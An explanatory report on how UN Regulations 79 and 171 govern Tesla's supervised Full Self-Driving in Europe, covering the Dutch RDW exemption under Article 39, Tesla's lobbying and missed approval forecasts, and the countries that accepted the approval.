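# Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving and the UN vehicle rules in Europe

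## How Europe approves driver assistance, and what Regulations 79 and 171 allow

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Tesla's driver assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets, while the driver must watch the road at all times and stays responsible for what the car does. This makes it a Level 2 system on the six-level scale that engineers use for driving automation. Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in November 2026, but most of the argument about it took place under the older name, shortened to FSD Supervised.

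The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. It had to use an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law because the United Nations rules that European countries apply did not provide for some of what the system does. EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on approving it for the whole Union. Tesla calls the UN rules outdated, while road-safety campaigners think they are already too permissive. Both complaints concern specific provisions, some of which set times to a tenth of a second.

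### Approval before sale

In the United States, a car maker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards and starts selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration intervenes later, through investigations and recalls, if something goes wrong. In European countries, a public authority must confirm that a new type of car meets the rules before the maker can sell it, a process called type approval. The maker submits a sample vehicle and a file on its design, the authority carries out tests and audits, and every car the maker then builds of that type must match the approved one.

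The difference matters most for functions the rules didn't anticipate. A steering function that no federal standard mentions can go on sale in the United States, but in Europe it can't be approved without a new rule or an exemption. The problem recurs with software because manufacturers must also notify the authority of changes to an approved type, and the authority decides whether those changes need new tests.

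WP.29, a forum in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopts vehicle regulations that the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries apply. The United States does not apply them to assisted driving, as the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, noted in *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025). A working party called GRVA prepares the texts on automated and connected vehicles. For driver assistance, a task force of governments and industry bodies writes the first draft.

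WP.29 then votes by qualified majority, a procedure that the European Commission (2025) set out in a proposal on the EU's position. Before each session, the member states agree on that position in a Council decision. Once a text passes, the countries that apply the regulation have six months to object before it binds them. The EU publishes the text in its Official Journal and keeps a list of the UN regulations that count towards EU approval. An annex in the files of the Council of the European Union adds the original version of R171, the newer of the two regulations discussed here, to that list.

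National authorities such as RDW grant the approvals. A certificate issued by one authority under the ordinary rules is valid in the other member states, so a manufacturer can choose where to apply.

### Regulation 79: the driver gives the order

UN Regulation No. 79, or R79, covers steering equipment, and until 2024 it was the only UN regulation under which a carmaker could get Level 2 steering approved. It divides automatic steering into categories. Category A covers parking and other manoeuvring at up to 10 km/h. Category B1 helps the driver keep the car in its lane. Category C performs a single manoeuvre, such as a lane change, when the driver commands it.

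The remaining categories, B2, D and E, are closer to what Tesla sells. A B2 system keeps the car in its lane for long stretches without further commands from the driver. A category D system proposes a manoeuvre and the driver confirms it. A category E system looks for possible manoeuvres and carries them out, one after another, without asking. WP.29 defined these categories but wrote no requirements for them. The 2018 amendments, in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), leave all three outside the regulation "until specific provisions are introduced", so no authority could approve such systems under it.

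For ordinary lane keeping (B1), the driver has to hold the wheel. If the car detects no hands for 15 seconds, it must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel. At 30 seconds the picture must turn red and a sound must start, and the system must switch itself off within another 30 seconds. R79 also lets makers design lane keeping for a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s² in passenger cars, about three tenths of gravity. A car doing 50 km/h reaches that limit in a bend with a radius of roughly 64 metres, so it has to slow down for the system to handle a tighter one.

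Lane changes (category C) are also allowed only on certain roads. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists, have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and have at least two lanes each way. The car has to confirm all this by two independent means, such as a map and a camera. In practice, this limits lane changes to motorways and roads built like them.

Suppose a driver on such a road comes up behind a lorry, with lane keeping already on. The move then goes as follows:

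- At 0 seconds the driver switches on the indicator by hand. Nothing else can start the procedure.
- For the first second the car may not begin to move towards the other lane.
- By 3 seconds, if the driver is not holding the wheel, a warning must appear.
- Between 3 and 5 seconds the front tyre reaches the lane marking. If the driver's hands are off the wheel at that point, or 5 seconds pass and the car has not got there, the system must cancel.
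- Less than 5 seconds after that, the rear wheels must be across. A lane change is therefore over within 10 seconds of the driver's signal.
- Lane keeping resumes, and the indicator goes off within half a second.

During the crossing the system may add no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration to what the curve of the road already produces. It must also leave room for traffic behind. The regulation has a formula for the smallest acceptable gap, in which *v* is the car's own speed and *u* the speed of the vehicle approaching in the target lane, both in metres per second:

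gap = 0.4 × (*u* − *v*) + (*u* − *v*)² ÷ 6 + 1 × *v*

The terms are the distance the other vehicle gains in the 0.4 seconds before its driver brakes, the distance it gains while braking at 3 m/s², and a remaining gap of one second. With the car at 100 km/h and the other vehicle approaching from behind at 130 km/h, they come to 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 metres. The system therefore has to call off the lane change if the other vehicle is less than about 43 metres behind. The formula also sets a minimum speed for changing lanes. This is normally about 85 km/h for a car whose sensors detect vehicles only up to 55 metres behind, the least that R79 accepts, because a vehicle doing 130 km/h could be just beyond that range.

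R79 does not allow a system to start a lane change on its own. With the same lorry ahead, suppose the system calculates that the left lane is faster, switches on the indicator and moves across while the driver watches. This breaks the rule from the start because the driver didn't operate the indicator, even if the car meets every other limit in the regulation and leaves twice the necessary gap. The time limit is also awkward in dense traffic, where a person might signal for ten seconds before somebody makes room. An R79 system has to abandon the lane change after five seconds and wait for the driver to signal again.

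### Regulation 171: the driver has to pay attention

WP.29 wrote a new regulation for "driver control assistance systems" (DCAS), the UN term for Level 2 systems, rather than fill in the empty categories one by one. According to the introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), its purpose is to approve systems that go beyond R79's limits, "filling an existing regulatory gap".

R79 has a separate set of figures for each use, whereas R171 has the maker declare what its system can do and where it stops working. The authority checks the claim by auditing the design file and testing the system on a track and on public roads. After approval, the maker must report serious crashes as soon as practical and submit data on the system's use at least once a year. Many of R171's provisions only require the system to "aim to" do something, because the drafters accepted that no Level 2 system copes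 with every situation and relied on the driver to handle the rest.

Because the system relies heavily on the driver's attention, R171 requires the car to monitor both hands and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds at more than 10 km/h, even at the dashboard, the car must ask the driver to look back at the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the request must intensify 3 seconds later, with a sound or vibration. The car must order the driver to take over within another 5 seconds, and must begin bringing itself to a stop by 18 seconds at the latest. If it has to do this more than once, the system must stay off for the rest of the drive.

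The original R171 is stricter than R79 about keeping hands on the wheel. Under R171, the car must ask a hands-off driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road, while R79 allows 15. R171's introduction also acknowledges that the monitoring cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

R171 classifies manoeuvres by how they begin. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the command unprompted, much as in R79's category C. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes the move and waits for the driver to confirm it. A system-initiated manoeuvre needs neither a command nor confirmation, only enough notice for the driver to react. Entering a destination does not confirm every turn on the way there, because under the definitions separate manoeuvres along a navigation route each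 need their own command or confirmation. Several moves count as one manoeuvre only if they follow closely on each other and serve a single aim, such as changing lanes to get through a junction.

R171 also distinguishes between types of road. A "highway" is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and every other road is "non-highway". Even the original version covers many non-highway manoeuvres, including turning at junctions, using roundabouts, steering round a parked car and pulling out of a parking space. In each case, the system must respond properly to traffic lights, crossings and other road users. R171 also relaxes some of R79's limits. A lane change may add 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration instead of 1 m/s², and the car may signal for more than 7 seconds before crossing into the next lane where national traffic law allows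 it.

A driver may set a speed above the posted limit, but the system may not offer a standing speed offset, which would always keep the car a set margin above the limit. When the limit drops below the set speed, the set speed must drop with it. Makers also may not describe their systems in ways that mislead customers about the level of automation.

### Three versions in just over two years

UN regulations change through numbered "series of amendments", and R171 has gone through them quickly. WP.29 voted on the original regulation in March 2024 and on the 01 series in March 2025, according to Japan's transport ministry in *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について* (2025).

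The original version of Regulation 171 took effect on 22 September 2024. It allows driver-initiated and driver-confirmed manoeuvres on all kinds of road, with hands on the wheel. Its section on system-initiated manoeuvres contains only the word "Reserved". WP.29 later removed the remaining references to such manoeuvres so that nobody would read them as permission. The vote was 41 to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

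The 01 series became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no government objected (United Nations, 2025). It allowed two things that carmakers had pressed for. On highways, the system may now withhold hands-on requests while the driver's eyes are on the road, which is what people usually mean by hands-off driving. The system may also begin manoeuvres itself, but the version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) allows this only on highways, including slip roads, and only while the system is not withholding hands-on requests.

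The 01 series therefore allows the overtaking move that R79 blocked at 0 seconds, with the driver's hands on the wheel. The system must announce the lane change early enough for the driver to refuse it. It may not proceed if it has issued an eyes-on request in the previous 7 seconds, and it must have detected the driver looking in the direction the manoeuvre requires. If the driver refuses, the system may not try the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision threatens. The 01 series keeps the ban on a standing speed offset.

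Germany, the Netherlands and the UK also wanted to resolve the long-standing gaps in R79. Their January 2025 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), would move any system that fits category B2 or E to the 01 series of R171 or a later series. A single UN regulation would then cover hands-free driving and manoeuvres the system chooses itself.

The 02 series lifts most of the restrictions in the 01 series. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the system may now initiate manoeuvres off the highway, and also when hands-on requests are withheld. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (ETSC, 2026) explains that the car may start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel only on motorways. Everywhere else, including in cities, the driver's hands must be on the wheel.

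Delegates made a late addition, the "highway-like road", so that systems could withhold hands-on requests there as well. This slightly blurred the boundary between highways and other roads. The definition listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between the directions, and no junctions or marked pedestrian crossings at road level. Cyclists and pedestrians may still be present.

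GRVA adopted the draft in January 2026, and WP.29's voting committee adopted the 02 series at its session of 23 to 26 June, according to the secretariat's note in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The usual six-month objection period means the 02 series cannot take effect before the last days of December 2026, so the 01 series will still be the newest version in force when EU member states meet on 15 December.

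### The argument in Geneva

The 02 series passed, but some delegations were uneasy about it. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked in January why the regulation changed so often and whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative raised a similar question. The task force's chair answered that each new series added uses and was never meant to fix safety faults in the previous one. This explains the frequent changes but doesn't answer the question about evidence. GRVA's chair reminded the meeting that a regulation ought to improve safety, and said that data would be welcome. There can't have been much data by then, because the original regulation had been in force for sixteen months and the 01 series for less than four.

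Norway also entered a reservation on the substance. Its representative liked the stronger driver monitoring but thought that allowing more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring DCAS too close to automated driving systems, the UN term for Level 3 and above, where the driver may stop supervising. R171 itself gives this concern some support. The introduction to its original version says that "the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it, and warns that drivers might come to confuse it with full automation. In June 2026 WP.29 adopted the 02 series and a separate regulation for automated driving systems at the same session. Cars under either regulation may start overtaking without asking for confirmation, but under R171 the driver must still be watching and remains responsible if something goes wrong.

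The highway-like road also met resistance in May. China's expert said that it did not fit Chinese road classes, Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring, and France's noted that it belonged in the 02 series only. The task force had already agreed in March to take a break before starting a fourth phase of work on R171, and had invited written proposals in the meantime, according to minutes listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Anything missing from the 02 series will therefore probably not be added for some time.

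### Where FSD Supervised fits

FSD Supervised starts manoeuvres itself on every kind of road and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep watching. No version of R171 covers that combination on ordinary city streets.

| Function | Original (September 2024) | 01 series (September 2025) | 02 series (adopted June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, hands on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
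| Lane change or city turn that the driver commands or confirms, hands on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motorway lane keeping, hands off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motorway lane change that the system starts, hands on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Motorway lane change that the system starts, hands off | No | No | Yes |
| City turn or lane change that the system starts, hands on | No | No | Yes |
| City turn or lane change that the system starts, hands off | No | No | No |

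## Tesla's case that the rules are outdated and slow

Tesla objected to Europe's steering rules years before it had FSD Supervised to sell there. In September 2017 it sent written amendments to the draft of R79's lane-change section, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments from Tesla, Inc. on GRRF-84-02 sent to the secretariat* (2017). The working party was then still debating basics, such as when to start counting a driver's reaction time. Tesla also presented its experience with lane keeping and automatic lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs says the presentation focused on R79's limits on sideways acceleration and distance.

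### The proposals in Geneva

From 2019 the detailed proposals came from AVERE, a European electric-vehicle association with close links to Tesla. AVERE's presentation to GRVA that September relied on a driving demonstration that Tesla had organised, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Marc Van Impe, the secretary of the task force that drafted R171, represented AVERE there while working as Tesla's policy lead for vehicle automation. *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)* (Bocharov and Van Impe, 2024) lists him under AVERE with a tesla.com e-mail address. At least one delegate treated AVERE's proposals as a single manufacturer's problem, though Van Impe's dual role doesn't prove that Tesla wrote them.

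In November 2019 AVERE asked GRVA to raise the limit on sideways acceleration in lane keeping from 3 to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or near-freezing weather. This would have let a car travelling at 50 km/h follow a bend with a radius of 48 metres instead of 64. A year later AVERE made a smaller request, to let the system exceed 3 m/s² by up to 40% for two seconds if a bend tightened unexpectedly. It also wanted more time for lane changes, and one version of its proposal would have allowed 15 seconds in total.

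The European Commission and the UK supported AVERE on both subjects, but the Netherlands repeatedly opposed it. In February 2020 the Dutch expert told GRVA that the manufacturer's handling problems came from its own design choices, not from the regulation, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. The Dutch expert also opposed the two-second allowance, because drivers might misunderstand what the car was doing and rely on it too much. AVERE withdrew that proposal in autumn 2021 and the one on lane-change timing in January 2023, when GRVA left the timing question to the R171 task force. GRVA did adopt one AVERE amendment in 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs, although the Dutch expert said it didn't improve safety. In 2026 the Dutch authority became the first in Europe to approve FSD Supervised.

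### The post of 22 November 2025

Tesla made its case in a post on X from its account for Europe and the Middle East, which *Elon Musk rages at Europe 'strangling itself'* (Reeves, 2025) quotes at length. Tesla wrote that some of the regulations were "outdated and rules-based" and made the system illegal in its current form, and that changing the system to comply would make it "unsafe and unusable in many cases". The company said it had adapted the system where it thought this reasonable, and had spent a year giving demonstrations in almost every EU country and asking for pilot programmes or exemptions. It now planned to prove compliance with existing rules and request an exemption for "yet-to-be-regulated behaviours".

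On an earnings call on 29 January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called Europe "a layer cake of regulations" and complained of "a mountain of paperwork" in the Netherlands (transcribed in Fortune, 2025). In November 2025 he wrote on X that Europe was "strangling itself with regulation".

Tesla argues that fixed rules are poorly suited to driving systems trained on data, that the rules change too slowly, and that the delay makes roads less safe. The evidence varies considerably from claim to claim.

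### Fixed rules and learned driving

FSD Supervised learned to drive from examples. Musk described it on the January 2025 call as "nothing but neural nets from photons to controls", meaning that it turns camera images into steering and pedal commands without engineers writing a separate rule for each situation. To make such a system obey a numerical limit, Tesla has to add something that overrides the network when the car reaches the limit. The override may come at a bad moment, as with R79's five-second limit on starting a lane change. In a bend that tightens, a system at its 3 m/s² limit has to brake mid-corner or leave the driver to add the extra steering needed. AVERE's two-second allowance addressed this second case, which is the best example of how a fixed number could make a car less safe.

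Both examples come from R79, but Tesla was applying under R171, which relies much less on fixed limits and had been in force for fourteen months by November 2025. When Van Impe left Tesla in late 2024, he called R171 a "step-change" towards "performance-based assessment", according to Teslarati's *Former Tesla executive warns of delays to European ADAS regulations*. The criticism that the rules are "rules-based" therefore fits R79 much better than R171.

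R171's main obstacle for Tesla was the driver's role. In a city, the versions then in force required the driver to keep hold of the wheel and command or confirm each turn. A neural network can wait for confirmation as easily as any other software. Tesla's stronger complaint is about usability, since a trip with thirty turns would need thirty confirmations, and a driver busy confirming turns may watch the road less. The drafters saw confirmation as a way to keep the driver involved. Experiments on drivers are needed to determine which effect is larger, and Tesla's point about learned driving doesn't help to answer that question.

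Tesla has also since changed more than the post suggested it could. Under pressure from France, Germany and other countries, it tightened driver monitoring and cut the maximum speed offset from 50% above the posted limit to 10%, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). R171 explicitly bans a standing speed offset, so this was never a "yet-to-be-regulated" behaviour.

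### How slow the rules were

Tesla's record in Geneva supports its claim that the rules are slow to change. AVERE raised the issue of lane-change timing in September 2019. European carmakers got a more flexible limit only five years later, when R171 took effect in September 2024, even though the Commission, the UK and Japan had all backed a change by early 2021.

After that the pace picked up. Tesla's software still moved faster:

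- In September 2024, the month in which the original R171 took effect, Tesla planned to release version 12.5.2 of FSD, with version 13 to follow in October, according to the roadmap that DevX (2024) reproduced.
- The 01 series became binding in September 2025. By the following January a Tesla was driving in California on version 14.2.2.3, as a photo caption in Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026) shows.
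- When RDW approved a version for the Netherlands in April 2026, Tesla was already preparing a more advanced one, The Next Web (2026) reported.

This comparison somewhat overstates Tesla's case. A new software version doesn't require a new regulation, because R171 sets conditions for what the car and driver do, and the manufacturer can improve the underlying network within them. The driver's job was the same in version 12 and version 14. The rules lagged because they didn't permit particular functions. WP.29 added most of those between March 2024 and June 2026, fast enough that China's delegate complained about how frequent the changes were.

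BMW and Ford obtained approvals for hands-off driving on European motorways under the same system of approval before sale. The European process could evidently admit new functions if they were limited. But motorways have no crossing traffic, cyclists or traffic lights, so these approvals are little evidence of how quickly any company could have obtained one for city streets.

The 01 series was the newest version in force when RDW approved FSD Supervised in April 2026. It didn't allow hands-off driving or system-initiated manoeuvres off the motorway, and it didn't allow the two together on the motorway.

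Van Impe had complained on leaving Tesla that the urban functions might have to wait "possibly until 2028". The 02 series will cover hands-on driving sooner than that, from around the turn of 2027, but hands-off driving in cities may take longer. No series covers it when the system also starts the manoeuvres, and none is scheduled to, so Tesla would have to wait for a new rule unless it got an exemption. The UK and Japan have said they would like to pause work on R171 altogether, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026).

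### Whether delay costs safety

Musk has said several times that the wait harms Europeans. *Tesla Claims Full Self-Driving Is Coming to Europe Soon. Regulators Say Nope* (Levin, 2025) quotes an X post in which Musk wrote that the wait "hurts the safety of people in Europe". On 22 July 2026 he wrote that France's delay in approving the system would cost lives. The French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, contested this the same day, according to *Musk Says FSD Delays in France Will Cost Lives* (Basenor, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells Tesla accessories.

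Tesla's argument holds if people crash less often when they supervise FSD than when they drive the same car themselves. Each month without FSD then leads to crashes that approval would have prevented, and a regulator who counts only the crashes that a new system causes will miss these. But the claim that FSD lowers the crash rate needs evidence from European roads, and in November 2025 Tesla offered little. It cited a million kilometres of internal testing in 17 countries. Western European countries typically have one road death for every hundred million or more kilometres driven, so almost any driver could be expected to cover a million kilometres without one. Electrek's *Tesla announces expected FSD approval date in Europe, regulators deny* pointed out that Tesla didn't publish how often its test drivers had to intervene.

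Tesla also had some control over the length of the delay. From September 2024 it could have sought approval for a version that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and confirm each turn. If FSD prevents crashes mainly by noticing hazards and braking in time, that version should have prevented many of them too. Yet according to heise's *Tesla FSD in the EU*, European owners in November 2025 still had only Autopilot, an older and simpler system that Tesla had hardly developed since turning its attention to FSD. Tesla would presumably answer that the restricted version was one of the "unsafe and unusable" ones. But it would have to show that this version was worse than Autopilot, which its customers were using instead.

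### The announced dates

Tesla's November 2025 post also said that RDW had "committed" to granting Dutch approval in February 2026 and asked owners to thank RDW. Two days later, RDW replied that it had agreed a schedule for Tesla to demonstrate in February that the system met the requirements, but hadn't promised approval. It didn't yet know whether the schedule would hold. RDW thanked the owners who had written and asked people to stop, because the messages were taking up customer-service time and would have "no impact whatsoever" on the schedule.

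In early 2026, Musk said in an interview at Tesla's German factory that the authorities had told him approval would come on 20 March, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) could be approved in the Netherlands next month*. Electrek reported that Tesla's European account then moved the date to 10 April and attributed it to RDW. RDW said that Tesla had "once again mentioned a date", confirmed that the assessment was in its final phase, and gave no date of its own.

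Tesla kept encouraging owners to lobby their governments, which irritated several national regulators, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s FSD rollout in Europe runs into the regulator scepticism* (2026). Tesla had told regulators in a confidential presentation to expect EU-wide approval by the third quarter of 2026. In September the EU postponed the vote from 6 October to December at the earliest, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD Europe Vote Pushed to December, Delaying Software Revenue* (2026).

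The table begins with the early-2025 target, but Musk had missed at least one earlier date. He said in early 2022 that FSD would reach Europe that summer. The table also includes a forecast from Tesla's January 2025 shareholder update (Tesla, 2025) and one that Musk made in Davos (Claims Journal, 2026).

| Announced | By | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Tesla | European launch in the first quarter of 2025 | No approval | DevX |
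| 29 January 2025 | Musk | EU approval in May 2025 | No approval | Fortune |
| 29 January 2025 | Tesla | European launch during 2025 | No launch | Tesla |
| 22 November 2025 | Tesla | Dutch approval in February 2026 | RDW denied the promise; no approval that month | Reeves |
| 22 January 2026 | Musk | European approval "hopefully next month" | No approval that month | Claims Journal |
| Early 2026 | Musk | Dutch approval on 20 March 2026 | Three weeks late | Teslarati |
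| March 2026 | Tesla | Dutch approval on 10 April 2026 | Approved that day | Electrek |
| By May 2026 | Tesla | EU approval in the second or third quarter of 2026 | No vote by the end of September | The Next Web |
| 3 December 2026 | Musk | EU approval in December 2026 | Undecided as of 5 December | Claims Journal |

Of the eight forecasts whose dates have passed, one came true. Tesla could cite the other seven as proof that Europe is slow, but some were unrealistic from the start. Lawyers in Pinsent Masons' *Tesla pushes for self-driving vehicles on EU roads by early 2025* called the early-2025 target "likely premature" and said it seemed to rest on R171. Tesla had reason to know this, because in March 2024, six months before the company published its roadmap, Van Impe co-presented the slides that left hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres to a second phase of work on R171. After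 that, testing took time as well as rule-writing. RDW's joint testing programme with Tesla began around September 2024 and ran for about eighteen months.

Musk was a little more careful in December 2026. He told shareholders that Tesla was praying for approval and thought Europe would probably grant it, according to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉 FSD 有望本月在欧洲和中国获得批准* (2026). The draft agenda for 15 December lists further discussion of the decision and only a possible vote.

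## The Dutch regulator's case for approval by exemption

RDW has made a narrower case than Tesla. EU law lets an authority approve a system that conflicts with a rule if the maker proves that the system is at least as safe as the rule requires. RDW concluded in April 2026 that Tesla had proved this. It didn't have to decide whether the UN rules were outdated or whether waiting for new ones caused deaths. The Netherlands has since been trying to persuade the rest of the EU.

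### Article 39, step by step

The exemption comes from Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which covers new technologies that are incompatible with existing vehicle rules. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies to a national authority and explains why its technology can't meet the rule.
2. It describes the effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level" of protection.
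3. It presents test descriptions and results that prove this.
4. The authority may then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It must send the file to the Commission and the other member states without delay.
5. Other countries may accept the provisional approval for their own territory. They only have to tell the granting authority in writing.
6. After a vote by the member states in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles (TCMV), the Commission decides whether to authorise approval for the whole EU. It may set restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles, but the approval must last at least 36 months.

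Tesla's application is confidential, but the system's main conflict with R171 is clear enough. The regulation had no provision for a car that starts its own manoeuvres in a city while the driver's hands are off the wheel. When RDW explained the Tesla approval, it pointed out that Ford's earlier approval for hands-off motorway driving also came through Article 39.

The equivalence test in Article 39 compares the new system with the protection that the waived requirements would have given. For FSD Supervised in a city, this means comparing hands-off driving, where the car chooses its own turns, with a system whose driver holds the wheel and confirms each turn. Evidence that FSD Supervised is safer than the average driver wouldn't prove equivalence, because the average driver may have an old car with no assistance. Tesla doesn't have to show that FSD Supervised is safer than the system it is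 compared with, only that it is equally safe.

If the Commission authorises the exemption, Article 40 of the European Union regulation requires it to start adapting the rule immediately. For a UN regulation, it must propose an amendment in Geneva. A yes vote in Brussels would therefore bring the issue of hands-off city driving back to WP.29, where the UK and Japan would rather pause work on R171. If WP.29 rejected the amendment, the Netherlands could ask the Commission to extend the approval, which would take another committee vote. An approval granted this December for the minimum period would run until December 2029.

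### What RDW tested

RDW worked on FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, describes more than 3,000 hours of testing with RDW's own equipment and more than 1,000 test runs. The testers drove on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe.

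Most of the 1.8 million kilometres must have come from Tesla. RDW's own testers can have driven only a small part, since covering the full distance in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h. RDW wrote that it had checked whether Tesla's data was complete, verifiable and accurate, and had validated how Tesla collected it. Its data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

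The origin of the data became a political question in The Hague. On 16 June the Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, denied that RDW had based its approval on Tesla's statistics, as Sterling reported in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. RDW's own testing partly supports him. A thousand test runs can show how a car handles particular junctions and hazards, but not how often it will crash over millions of kilometres. RDW needed Tesla's data for that, even if it checked the data carefully.

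RDW compared test vehicles running FSD Supervised with the most recent Tesla models without it. This is a better baseline than the national average, because a new Tesla has automatic emergency braking and good crash protection whether or not FSD is on. Comparing the test vehicles with all cars would attribute the benefits of a new car to the software.

A bigger problem is that the people supervising FSD in the test vehicles weren't ordinary customers, since European owners couldn't use FSD Supervised before April 2026. They probably watched the road more closely than ordinary owners would, and the safety of a supervised system depends heavily on the driver's attention. RDW gives no crash rates for either group in its explanation. It also doesn't specify whether drivers in the baseline cars were using Autopilot or steering for themselves, which matters because the legal test compares one assistance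 system with another.

### From "safer" to "at least as safe"

In its April statement, RDW called FSD Supervised "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict and continuous monitoring of the driver. In June, citing the same monitoring, it called the system "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". RDW didn't explain the change, but it may have changed its public wording to match Article 39, which requires only equivalence. Still, anyone who cites the Dutch approval as official proof that the system is safer is relying on a claim that RDW softened within about two months. Both versions compare the system only with other assistance systems, so neither supports Musk's claim that the wait is causing deaths.

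Both versions depend on the monitoring. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel, and a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings temporarily loses the use of the system. RDW presumably reasons that hands on the wheel were only ever a sign of attention, so a car that observes attention more directly doesn't need to require them there. This is plausible, although a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else, as R171 acknowledges.

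RDW also rejects comparisons with the United States, where drivers have used FSD for much longer. It argues that Europe approves vehicles before sale and sets stricter requirements, and that European cars run different software versions with different functions. Only the difference in software affects how the car drives, and RDW didn't describe it in any detail. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much of the American record applies to Europe.

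The argument also means that good American safety statistics wouldn't count in favour of the European version. A Reuters investigation in May found serious flaws in the statistics that Tesla publishes for American FSD. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) likewise acknowledged that those findings don't apply directly to the European version.

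### The first months on Dutch roads

For now, RDW requires Tesla to report data on the system's use every month instead of once a year, and it can investigate further or impose measures if it finds a problem in the data.

According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands by mid-June "without any relevant incidents". RDW didn't define a relevant incident. The distance averages about 600 kilometres per car in a little over two months, much less than a typical Dutch car covers. The total may include only driving with the system switched on, or many owners may have received the software late.

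This record makes it unlikely that the system is grossly dangerous, but it can't establish much more. If an event hasn't happened in *n* kilometres, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 24 million kilometres, that is one relevant incident every 8 million kilometres. At one death per hundred million kilometres, roughly the upper end for Western Europe, ordinary driving would produce an average of 0.24 deaths over the same distance. If FSD Supervised doubled the risk, the average would be 0.48, and there would still be a 62% chance of no deaths.

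### The countries that followed

Eleven countries had accepted the Dutch approval by late November. Lithuania was the first, and Estonia followed on 29 May. Both simply recognised the Dutch certificate, according to Eleport's *Tesla FSD Europe Approval Status per Country in 2026* (2026), while Denmark and Belgium read the file before accepting it. The Flemish mobility minister, Annick De Ridder, authorised about 5,000 kilometres of tests in Flanders and then accepted the approval for all of Belgium.

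Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia and Slovakia joined over the summer and early autumn. Latvia became the tenth country with an approval, as Schock (2026) reported in *Tesla TAD*. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Italy followed about ten days later, bringing the total to twelve. Greece had announced in May that it would introduce a bill to do the same, but Prior (2026) didn't list it among the twelve in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*.

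Article 39 doesn't require an accepting country to run any tests, which helps explain the speed. The twelve approvals therefore rest largely on RDW's work and are not independent findings of safety. Belgium's 5,000 kilometres are about 0.3% of the distance in the Dutch file.

The populations below are Eurostat's figures for January 2025, when the EU had about 450 million people.

| Country | Approved or accepted (2026) | Population (millions) | Running share of EU population |
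|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 April | 18.0 | 4.0% |
| Lithuania | By May | 2.9 | 4.6% |
| Estonia | 29 May | 1.4 | 5.0% |
| Denmark | 9 June | 6.0 | 6.3% |
| Belgium | 10 June | 11.9 | 8.9% |
| Slovenia, Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia | Mid-June to October | 22.3 | 13.9% |
| Latvia | Late October | 1.9 | 14.3% |
| Finland | 10 November | 5.6 | 15.5% |
| Italy | About 20 November | 58.9 | 28.6% |

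### The file in Brussels

Three days after the Dutch approval, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, RDW's general manager of type approvals, said the authority had notified the Commission of its plan to seek EU-wide approval, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026).

RDW presented the file to the TCMV on 5 May, for information only. The organisers extended the session from the planned 20 minutes to an hour, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe*. The committee discussed the file at one more meeting, again without voting.

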